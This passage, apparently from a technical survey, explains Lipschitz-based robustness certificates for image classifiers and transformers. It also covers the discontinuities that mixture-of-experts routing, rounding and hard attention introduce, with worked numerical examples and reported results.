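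At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model certifies only half a percentage point more images than a BRONet model trained with extra images and more than 20 times smaller. At radius 1, the gain is 8 points, but over a model 40 times smaller. LipNeXt also remains far less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

However, LipNeXt was still improving with size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer model four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers gained nothing. The simpler layers also keep training fast. On the same eight processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt model and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

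Lipschitz constants can also certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) bound how many pixel labels an attacker can change with a single budget for the whole image. Their method computes a radius for each pixel, sorts the radii from smallest to largest, and adds up their squares until the sum exceeds the square of the budget. With radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.25, at most two labels can change, since 0.01 + 0.04 is below 0.0625 but adding 0.09 exceeds it. Certifying a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input.

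### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue, in response to critics, that a small Lipschitz constant limits what a network can represent when it predicts a number, but not when it chooses a label. If a classifier has constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a classifier with constant 1 that chooses the same labels. To demonstrate that such networks can fit difficult data, they replaced the labels of CIFAR-100 images with random ones and trained a network with constant 1 that reproduced 99.96% of them.

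An accurate classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore exists, but its certificates may be useless. Dividing ResNet-18's scores by its Lipschitz constant divides its margins by the same amount, so its certified radii stay as small as before.

Béthune and colleagues blame the lower accuracy of constrained networks mainly on the training loss. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x), the usual cross-entropy loss is

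log(1 + e^(−τ y f(x))),

where τ is a setting that they call the temperature, normally 1. A network with constant 1 can't give very different scores to images that are close together. Suppose one image has a score of 0.5 on the correct side of zero and another has a score of 0.5 on the wrong side. With τ = 1, training pushes the correct image's score up 61% as strongly as it corrects the wrong one. With τ = 20, this falls to about 0.005%, and training concentrates on the mistake.

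A low temperature therefore favours large average margins, even when this causes errors. Béthune and colleagues prove that in the low-temperature limit, the resulting classifier can be almost as bad as guessing. A high temperature favours accuracy and allows small margins. With a well-chosen temperature, a small network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In an unconstrained network, training can reduce the loss just by making the scores larger. For f(x) = Wx with inputs −1 and 1 and matching labels, every positive W classifies both inputs correctly, yet the loss keeps falling as W grows. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the cross-entropy loss tends to zero, the Lipschitz constant tends to infinity. In one of their MNIST experiments, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Some of the very large Lipschitz constants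 of ordinary networks may therefore be unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

Chiron and colleagues keep the temperature fixed and vary the constant L. This has the same effect, because a network with constant L is L times a network with constant 1. They trained the same constrained architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of L:

| Constant L | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Correct under attack, 0.5 |
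|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves every column, so the low accuracy at L = 1 is largely the result of a poor setting, which supports Béthune and colleagues. Beyond 4, accuracy rises while certified accuracy falls. This is a real tradeoff, caused by the size of the certified radius relative to the distances between images. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d, whatever the loss or the constant.

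The network with L = 128 is 4 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18, although its constraint is so loose that it certifies almost nothing. That difference may come from the constrained architecture rather than from the constant. The certificates can also miss a lot of robustness. At L = 128, they cover 0.8% of images at a radius of 0.141, but the attacks in the last column failed on 32.8% at the larger radius of 0.5.

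Chiron and colleagues also propose a way to choose L automatically. After each pass through the data, they raise L if the network's confidence is lower than its accuracy, and reduce L if it is higher. On CIFAR-10, L settles near 35, with an accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%. To get larger radii, they subtract a fixed amount from the correct label's score during training, so the network must produce a larger margin. Subtracting 3 gave an accuracy of 76.9% and a certified accuracy of 63.1%.

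### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A small Lipschitz constant is of little use if the program that computes the certificates is wrong. Besides the bug that made constants too small, Tobler and colleagues found that the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues approved any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an output has a margin of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output.

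Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a specification. Their specification requires that if the certifier approves an output for radius e, every input within Euclidean distance e of the original gets the same label. The proof covers both the code that computes the Lipschitz bounds once and the code that then checks each output.

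The earlier certifier estimated spectral norms with the power method, which can stop below the true value. The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the bounds are:

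- √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.162 at the start;
- (81 + 1)^(1/4) ≈ 3.009 after one step;
- (6,561 + 1)^(1/8) ≈ 3.00006 after two steps.

The true norm is 3, and stopping at any step gives a valid bound on it. The program calculates with exact fractions, and whenever it rounds a number, it adds an allowance proven to cover the error.

Tobler and colleagues added three standard results to their Dafny proof as axioms. These are the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration, that the spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm and that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of M's. The specification describes a dense ReLU network without biases, so the proof does not cover LipNeXt, which has biases, shifts and a different activation. The specification also assumes exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds.

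For networks trained to have small product bounds, the verified certifier loses almost no certified accuracy. On MNIST, it proved 95.40% of test images correct and robust at radius 0.3, only 0.01 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Computing the constants took 17 minutes, and each output then took about 8 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the constants took 19 hours, and certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%. The network itself was only 57.7% accurate, which suggests that dense ReLU networks are too limited for this task.

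### Changes outside the certified radius

All these certificates measure change by pixel distance, which often does not match human judgement. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the change has size 0.217, more than 36/255. Two levels give 0.435, just beyond the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, one level gives 1.52, so even a certificate with radius 1 does not cover it.

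Moving an object changes an image much more. If a 32 × 32 image has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1, a distance of 9.8. This is 23 times the largest radius in the table, although the picture shows the same thing. Rotation, cropping and changes of lighting can change an image just as much. A classifier may handle these changes well, but its certificate does not guarantee that it will.

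The margin argument also works with distances other than Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues describe text classifiers with certificates in which distance is measured in edits to the input. A similar certificate for shifted photographs would need a distance under which a one-pixel shift is small, and a proof that each layer has a small Lipschitz constant under that distance.

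## Transformers: self-attention is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant

Every layer of LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on all inputs. The attention layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant.

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Self-attention then replaces each vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence. For vectors x₁, …, xₙ, it computes

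yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) and sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d.

Q, K and V are learned matrices. Q xᵢ is the query of token i, K xⱼ is the key of token j, and both have d coordinates. The score sᵢⱼ is larger when the query and the key point in similar directions, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A transformer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and alternates them with ordinary feedforward layers.

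### Two tokens are enough

Take two tokens with one coordinate each, u and t, and let all three matrices equal 1. The first token has a score of u² with itself and ut with the other token. At u = 0 both scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the first output is t/2. The slope of this output in u is

t²/4 + 1/2,

which is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. With t = 100, moving u from −0.05 to 0.05 raises the output from 0.6 to 99.3. The output never jumps, but no single number bounds the slope for every t.

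Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, used this idea to prove that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any of the usual norms. When one token is zero, the slope of attention contains the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not make it Lipschitz.

Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies inputs together, as the function x² does. The softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, as Luo and colleagues show. In the example, one factor of t comes from the score ut and the other from the value t that the weight multiplies. Because of these products, Khromov and Singh could compute an upper bound for ResNet-50 but only measured slopes for a vision transformer.

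### Restricting the inputs

Like x², attention has a local Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this restriction unimportant in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. The size of the constant still matters, though. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if n tokens all have Euclidean length at most R, the constant of one head is at most

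√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^(1/2),

where A = KᵀQ/√d. For a fixed R, this grows like the square root of the sequence length. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = R = 1, it is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000.

The square root arises because many tokens may attend to the same one. If all n tokens put nearly all their weight on one token, moving it by a distance of 1 moves each of the n outputs by about 1, so the combined output moves by about √n in Euclidean length. Castin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, up to sequence lengths far beyond those in use. On real text of up to 100 tokens, the slopes they measured in the language model BERT grew more slowly, roughly like n^(1/4). Inputs they built to be difficult reached the √n rate.

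They also give a bound that does not depend on n:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

With all three quantities equal to 1, this is about 30 for any number of tokens. But it grows exponentially with R², so it is useful only for short vectors.

### Layer normalization moves the problem

Most transformers already keep the inputs to attention in a bounded region. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. With 768 coordinates, a scale of 1 and no shift, no normalized token is longer than √768, or about 27.7. If R is √768 and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are still 1, the first bound for 100 tokens is about 26,600 and the second is about 10⁶⁷⁰.

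However, the normalization has a slope of its own. Unlike batch normalization at inference, it computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each token. Here too, software adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing. A token with coordinates (u, −u) then has a first output of

u / √(u² + ε).

At u = 0 the slope is 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001. Moving u from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output from about −0.95 to 0.95. If ε were 0, the output would be −1 for every negative u and 1 for every positive u, with a jump at u = 0.

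This slope is harmless if a verifier can show that the variance stays well above zero. With a variance of at least 0.25 throughout the region, the slope is at most 2. A global bound, however, has to allow for the worst case in every layer. GPT-2 small, a language model that Ataei (2026) analyses in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, has 12 blocks with two normalizations each. Even if every attention and feedforward part had Lipschitz constant 1, multiplying the worst-case slopes of these 24 normalizations would give a bound of about 10⁶⁰.

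### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues instead changed the score to make attention Lipschitz on all inputs. Their L2 attention replaces the dot product with minus the squared distance between the query and the key. In the two-token example, a distant token now gets almost no weight, and the slope of the first output with respect to u never exceeds about 1.3, however large t is.

L2 attention is Lipschitz only if the queries and keys use the same matrix. Even then, its Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens n, roughly like √n log n in the Euclidean norm and log n in the maximum norm.

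### Training a transformer under a fixed bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the dot product and controlled everything around it. Their design makes these changes:

- They remove layer normalization and cap the size of the embeddings.
- They divide the scores by d instead of √d. If every coordinate of a query and a key is 1, the dot product is d, so the usual score is √d and theirs is 1.
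- In a network with N layers, each block's output gets a weight of 1/N and its input a weight of (N − 1)/N. An ordinary residual block adds the two, which can double the bound at every layer even if the block has constant 1.
- After every training step, they limit the norms of the weight matrices. This works best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm.

The first step in computing the Lipschitz bound is to bound how large the vectors can become at each layer, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on their size. The second step is to combine the constants of the blocks. The size of a change is the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates at the token that changes most.

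They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

To match the baseline, the constrained model needed four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose, because the activations they measured stayed small. Constraining the weights also made training stable without any normalization, whereas the same design failed to train without those constraints.

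A low bound was easier to reach on a smaller task. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. At the larger scale, this design and this way of computing the bound did not give both high accuracy and a small bound, but that doesn't show that an accurate language model must have a large Lipschitz constant.

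A theoretical follow-up asks what a transformer with constant 1 can represent. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use an attention layer that subtracts a multiple η of the weighted average from the token x:

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ A xⱼ.

Here the same matrix A produces both the scores and the values. The weighted average is then the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent. The step never moves two points further apart if η is small enough. If the other tokens are fixed at 0 and t and A = 1, the slope at x = 0 is 1 − ηt²/4. The variance t²/4, which made ordinary attention steep, now reduces the slope, to 1/2 when η = 2/t².

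Furuya and colleagues prove that deep networks of this kind can approximate any suitable target function on a bounded region, regardless of the number of tokens. The Lipschitz constant of 1 applies only when the token x changes and the rest of the sequence (the context) stays fixed. For changes to the context, the constant is finite but depends on the region and the depth. This limitation is serious for a language model because an attacker can usually change the context too.

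### A word swap is not a small change

Unlike an image, a text cannot change by a tiny amount, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. A function from texts to scores is therefore trivially continuous, like a program with integer inputs. A verifier has to work with the embeddings to get a useful bound.

Suppose the embeddings of "good" and "great" are 1.2 apart, and a verifier has computed a local Lipschitz constant for a ball of radius 0.1 around "good". If the ball contains no other token's embedding, the certificate covers no other text. To cover replacing "good" with "great", the bound must hold along the whole line segment between the two embeddings, and the margin must be large enough for a change of 1.2. Most points on this segment do not correspond to any token, so the bound may be larger because of steep slopes that no text can produce.

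Even the model with a bound of 10 fails this test. Two perpendicular embeddings with an RMS of 1 are 1.41 apart, so swapping one for the other may change the scores by an RMS of 14. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is a Euclidean change of about 3,200, and a certificate would need a margin of about 4,500. By comparison, the largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues measured in this model was 14.

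The alternative is to try all the swaps, which takes 50,000 runs of the model for one position and 3 × 10²³ for five. Ataei shows a much faster way for a single attention head. Suppose the query is fixed, each other position has a list of allowed tokens, and we want to know whether one coordinate of the output can exceed r. An allowed token with score s and value h contributes eˢ(h − r). The output can exceed r exactly when these contributions can add up to more than zero, so we can pick the token with the largest contribution at each position separately. With 10 positions and 20 allowed tokens each, this takes 200 evaluations instead of 10¹³. If the query can change too, we repeat the calculation for each allowed query.

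If the vectors can instead vary continuously within boxes, and the query varies too, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei computes an upper bound for such regions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the region's radius. On every head of GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than the one from the standard method, which passes linear bounds through each operation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results cover one head at a time, and a certificate for a whole model would also have to account for how the changes affect later layers.

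### What a continuous transformer cannot tell apart

A small change to a text can also be defined as a change to a small share of its tokens. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove that many transformers are continuous in this sense. For every tolerance ε there is a share δ such that, if two prompts of the same length end in the same token and differ in at most a share δ of their positions, their next-token probabilities are within ε of each other. The same δ works for prompts of every length.

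The theorem covers transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. The vectors that encode positions must stay bounded, and every operation must be continuous but need not be Lipschitz. Continuity requires a positive constant in layer normalization.

The main reason is that attention computes an average. If all scores lie between −s and s, no token out of n can have a weight above e^(2s)/n. For s = 2 and 10,000 tokens, this limit is about 0.5%. The proof is hardest for changes near the start of the prompt, where there are few tokens to average over and a change can spread to the tokens that follow.

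Continuity then limits which patterns one model can learn. Suppose a transformer continues a long run of zeros with another zero, and the probability of zero always exceeds that of the next most likely token by some fixed margin. By continuity, it must also predict zero for any long prompt that ends in zero and has a share of ones below some threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the model can't learn a sequence with a one at every 200th position, because it will predict zero each time a one is due. The argument is the same as for a certified radius, but here the correct output changes within the radius. Pasten and colleagues conclude that no single transformer of this kind can learn every periodic sequence, although a single transformer can learn any given finite set of them.

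The theorem does not give the size of δ, which could be extremely small. For s = 10, the limit e^(2s)/n is below 1 only for prompts of more than 485 million tokens. A model with large scores can therefore react to a single token in any prompt of realistic length.

Pasten and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in practice by giving several language models a sequence of 190 zeros and changing some of the zeros. Changing one never altered the predicted next token, and changing nine altered it in only two of the models. This is weak evidence, since zero is still a sensible guess after a sequence that is almost all zeros.

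A second test used 100 short Python functions, each with a correct version and a version in which one wrong token caused a syntax error. The models had to say whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer between the two versions in 21% of cases, and Phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models changed their answers more often than smaller ones. These failures fit the theorem, but a model may also miss an error because it has not learned Python's syntax well enough.

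A model can get around the theorem by giving up the fixed margin and becoming less certain as the prompt grows. It can also multiply its attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length, so that one token can keep a large weight in a long prompt. In the experiments, this scaling made the predictions noticeably more sensitive to changed tokens. The theorem also does not apply if the model writes out intermediate reasoning whose length grows with the prompt.

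The last way is to set the constant in layer normalization to zero, which allows a discontinuity. Pasten and colleagues cite an earlier construction by Chiang and Cholak that does this to decide whether a sequence has an even or odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the correct answer, so a transformer covered by the theorem cannot keep a fixed margin on this task at every length.

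## Mixture-of-experts routing: how discrete choices put jumps back into neural systems

The continuity results for transformers assume that every operation in the network is continuous. Many of the largest language models, including DeepSeek's, contain a discontinuous operation called a mixture of experts. It replaces the feedforward part of a block with a set of separate feedforward networks (the experts), only a few of which process each token. This allows the model to have many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts and runs 8 of them for each token, so a token uses only about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters.

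A small network called the router chooses the experts. It is usually a single affine map that gives expert i the score zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for a token's vector x. Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest scores. A softmax turns those k scores into weights gᵢ, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs Eᵢ(x).

### The jump at a tie

Suppose the input is a single number x, there are two experts and k = 1. The scores are x and −x, so the first expert runs when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Let E₁(x) = 3 + x and E₂(x) = 1 − x. The scores and the experts all have Lipschitz constant 1, but the layer's output jumps from 1 to 3 as x increases through 0. The size of the jump, 2, is the difference between the experts' outputs at the tie.

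This layer is the program "if x > 0 then 3 + x else 1 − x", so by the rule for conditional branches, it is continuous only if the two sides agree where the guard flips. If the second expert computed 3 − x, the layer would compute 3 + |x| and the tie would cause no jump. Some models start training with identical copies of one network as their experts, so ties cause no jumps at first. Training then makes the copies differ, and nothing in ordinary training makes them agree at ties.

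Many routers apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting an expert, so the selected expert's output is multiplied by a weight below 1. In the example, both weights are 1/2 at the tie, so the output still jumps, from 0.5 to 1.5, but by half as much as without the weights. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) describes a case in which two weights shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Top-1 selection turns these into (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.51).

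The same happens for any k. When experts i and j swap places at the threshold, their scores are equal, so each would get the same weight g, and the other experts keep theirs. The output therefore jumps by

g ‖Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖.

Softmax weights are always positive, so the jump disappears only if the two experts' outputs are equal. The weight g is the smallest of k weights that add up to at most 1, so it can't exceed 1/k. In a layer that runs 8 experts for each input, a swap changes the output by at most an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs.

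Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured such a jump in a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They moved an input straight across a tie in smaller and smaller steps, and the difference in output settled at a fixed value above zero. They had searched for a tie with a large jump, so the experiment does not show how large a typical jump is.

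### Weights that fall to zero

ReMoE removes the jump by using ReLU(zᵢ) as the weight of expert i, with no softmax and no ranking. The layer in the example then computes

ReLU(x)(3 + x) + ReLU(−x)(1 − x),

which approaches 0 from both sides of x = 0. An expert switches on or off only where its weight is zero, so the two sides of the branch agree whatever the experts compute.

The number of active experts now varies from token to token. To control the average, Wang, Zhu and Chen add a penalty on the weights during training. They make it 20% stronger after a step with too many active experts and weaker after a step with too few. Most experts run during roughly the first 100 steps, but this adds little to training overall. A training run of about 120 hours took 0.7% longer than with top-k routing and reached a slightly lower loss. The largest models they tested had about a billion active parameters.

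ReMoE's layer is continuous but, like attention, it multiplies functions of the input together. For positive x, the example computes 3x + x², which has no global Lipschitz constant. On a bounded region, the slope is at most the sum of two terms. One comes from the experts' slopes, and the other from the weights' slopes multiplied by the sizes of the experts' outputs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) derives a bound of this form for mixtures with smooth weights.

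A soft mixture keeps the softmax and runs every expert. In the example, its output is 2 at the tie and approaches 2 from both sides. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) shows how differently top-1 and soft mixtures can behave when training changes a router weight θ. In its example, one expert always returns 1 and the other always returns −1. As θ approaches zero, the top-1 output flips between 1 and −1 infinitely often, while the soft mixture returns θ² sin(x/θ)/2, which is Lipschitz in θ.

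Running every expert takes more computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have to run 128 per layer instead of 8. Two other continuous designs need less computation. Soft MoE gives each expert weighted averages of the tokens, and SMEAR averages the experts' parameters to make a single expert. But Wang, Zhu and Chen point out that both need information about all the tokens in the text, so they do not suit a model that generates one token at a time.

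Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-k routing and smooth it only near ties. Besides the top k experts, they run any expert whose score is within ε of the k-th highest, and multiply its weight by a factor that rises from 0 at distance ε to 1 at the tie. With ε = 0.2, the smoothing applies between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 in the example, where the output now rises continuously from 1.1 to 3.1. The average slope there is 10, but with their smoothing curve the local slope exceeds 100 in places. A wider band would allow gentler slopes but run more experts. They allow an average of half an extra expert per token.

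### Rounding alone can switch experts

Exact ties are rare because they lie on surfaces with no volume. But on a computer, rounding can change which expert is chosen in a near-tie, because it makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Reinforcement learning for language models often exposes these jumps. One program generates answers quickly, and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the model. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so rounding differences can change which expert a token goes to. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared two widely used programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of routing decisions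 differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without routing). To find out how much of the difference between the models came from routing, they recorded the experts chosen during generation and forced the training program to use the same ones. This reduced the divergence to 0.00075, eliminating almost 90% of the difference. Gazeau and colleagues replay choices in the same way in their analysis of Dijkstra's algorithm.

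It is less clear how much these switches harm training. Ma and colleagues report that training could collapse, in one run after 120 steps, and that replaying the routes prevented this. On the same model, *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but the reward rose in the same way with or without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, warns that replay may have a limited effect when generation and training run asynchronously, because the mismatch then has many other causes.

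Rounding can also change the text users see. At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

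The differences arose because a server processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. When the researchers used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on Qwen3-8B, these routines raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34%.

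This experiment does not distinguish switches between experts from switches between tokens. A dense model has no experts, but its choice of the most probable token can still change. Fixing the order of addition makes the output repeatable but does not make it continuous, just as a step function always gives the same output for the same input but jumps at zero.

### Proofs about a routed model

One way to verify a routed layer is to prove that the routing stays the same. If the layer runs expert i but not expert j, the distance from its input x to a tie between them is

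(zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

The smallest such distance over all pairs is a certified radius for the routing. Within it, the layer always runs the same experts and is continuous, so the usual methods apply. For later layers, a verifier must also bound how far each token's vector can move. In a whole language model, the radius would often be tiny. In the study by Ma and colleagues, rounding alone moved 94% of the tokens outside the radius in at least one layer.

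The other way is to allow a switch and include the jump in the bound. In the example, inputs between −t and t give outputs between 1 and 3 + t. This bound proves that the output is positive on the whole range, even though it jumps by 2. The bound can't prove that the output is above 2, which is false for slightly negative x. A jump therefore matters only if it is large enough to use up the margin. A verifier can treat smaller jumps like rounding errors and subtract a bound on their effect from the margin.

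Many switches seem to have small effects. The divergence of 0.0015 is low for a model in which nearly every token changed experts somewhere. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* likewise found that changes in routing often reduce accuracy only slightly. But some tokens are affected much more. The two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often for the routed model as for the dense one.

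An average over inputs can be continuous even when individual outputs are not. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) assumes that the probability of an input lying within distance t of any flat surface is at most a constant times t. A small change to the router's weights then switches the experts for only a small share of inputs, so the average squared change in the expert weights is small. This helps predict how well a model will learn, but gives no guarantee for a particular input near a tie.

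Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, propose a weaker condition than unchanged routing. They certify that if a few words change, the chosen experts stay within a larger pool, and then certify the predictions of the network restricted to that pool. Both steps randomly mask words, and the guarantee holds with high probability. To keep the first step manageable, they count which experts the whole text uses most often rather than certifying each token's route.

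They also report that standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates that existing masking methods issued on a sentiment dataset and, in the best case, none of those issued by their own method. They blame routing, but this is doubtful. Certificates based on random noise hold for any fixed function, with or without jumps, and a routed model is still one function from texts to labels. A broken certificate must have another cause, such as a sampling error or an attack on the model without the random masking that the certificate assumes.

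### Other operations with jumps

Taking the highest score causes a jump wherever the top two scores tie. For a single label, a verifier can prove that the margin between those scores is large enough to keep the label from changing. Text generation is harder because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. To prove that a 1,000-token answer stays the same, a verifier must prove a sufficient margin at all 1,000 steps.

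**Rounding to a few levels** makes a network smaller and faster. Rounding only the weights leaves the network Lipschitz, because the weights are still fixed. Rounding the values passed between layers causes jumps halfway between levels, but their size is bounded. If the levels are a distance s apart, rounding moves each value by at most s/2. If the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, the output moves by at most Ls/2. For values between −1 and 1 and L = 10, this bound is about 0.04 with 256 levels and 0.67 with 16.

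Floating-point rounding is harder to cover because the order of operations may vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the ideal network does not cover the deployed one, even if the verifier calculates in full precision. An attacker can build a network that misbehaves only in a particular deployment environment.

**Hard attention** uses only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, as *Guess-Verify-Refine* (2026) describes it, computes a quick index score for every earlier position and keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest scores. The output can jump when a position enters or leaves this set. The index scores are separate from the attention weights, so a position with a large attention weight could drop out. If the attention weights decided the selection, the position at the threshold would have a weight of at most 1/2,048.

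A verifier can still bound the difference from full attention. If the dropped positions have total weight δ and no value vector is longer than R, the two outputs differ by at most 2δR. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) studies guarantees of this kind. Breaking exact ties by position, as *HyScale* (2026) does, makes the selection repeatable but does not remove the jumps.

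Programs that find objects in images commonly end by removing overlapping detections, because the network usually proposes several boxes for each object. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes the standard algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring box, removes every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The output can jump in two ways. If the scores of two overlapping boxes cross, the output switches from one box to the other, which may hardly matter if the boxes are nearly the same. If an overlap crosses the threshold, a box appears or disappears.

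*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) instead returns a box that encloses all the overlapping candidates. For two candidates, the result is the same whichever has the higher score, so this branch satisfies the program rule, but the output can still jump at the overlap threshold. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes interval bounds on the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, but leaves suppression to future work. *Detection as Regression* (2020) treats the whole detector, including suppression, as a black box and uses random noise to certify bounds on the boxes' coordinates.

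**Calls to ordinary code** can make a system's output jump wherever a branch condition changes. A verifier can bound the network's outputs and then use program logic to check the code for every value within those bounds. If the code is Lipschitz, multiplying its constant by the network's gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole system. Suppose a network with constant L in the maximum norm estimates the lengths of N roads, and a program uses them to compute the shortest route. The computed distance then has a constant of at most NL, although the recommended route can still change abruptly. When a language model writes the call as text, it may be impossible to usefully bound its output. The verifier can then ignore the network and prove that the code is safe for every call the code accepts.

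## A gear-shift program and an image classifier: making a function continuous by adding noise

We can remove a jump by adding random noise to the input and averaging the outputs. If f is any function and the noise ε has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed function is

f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε).

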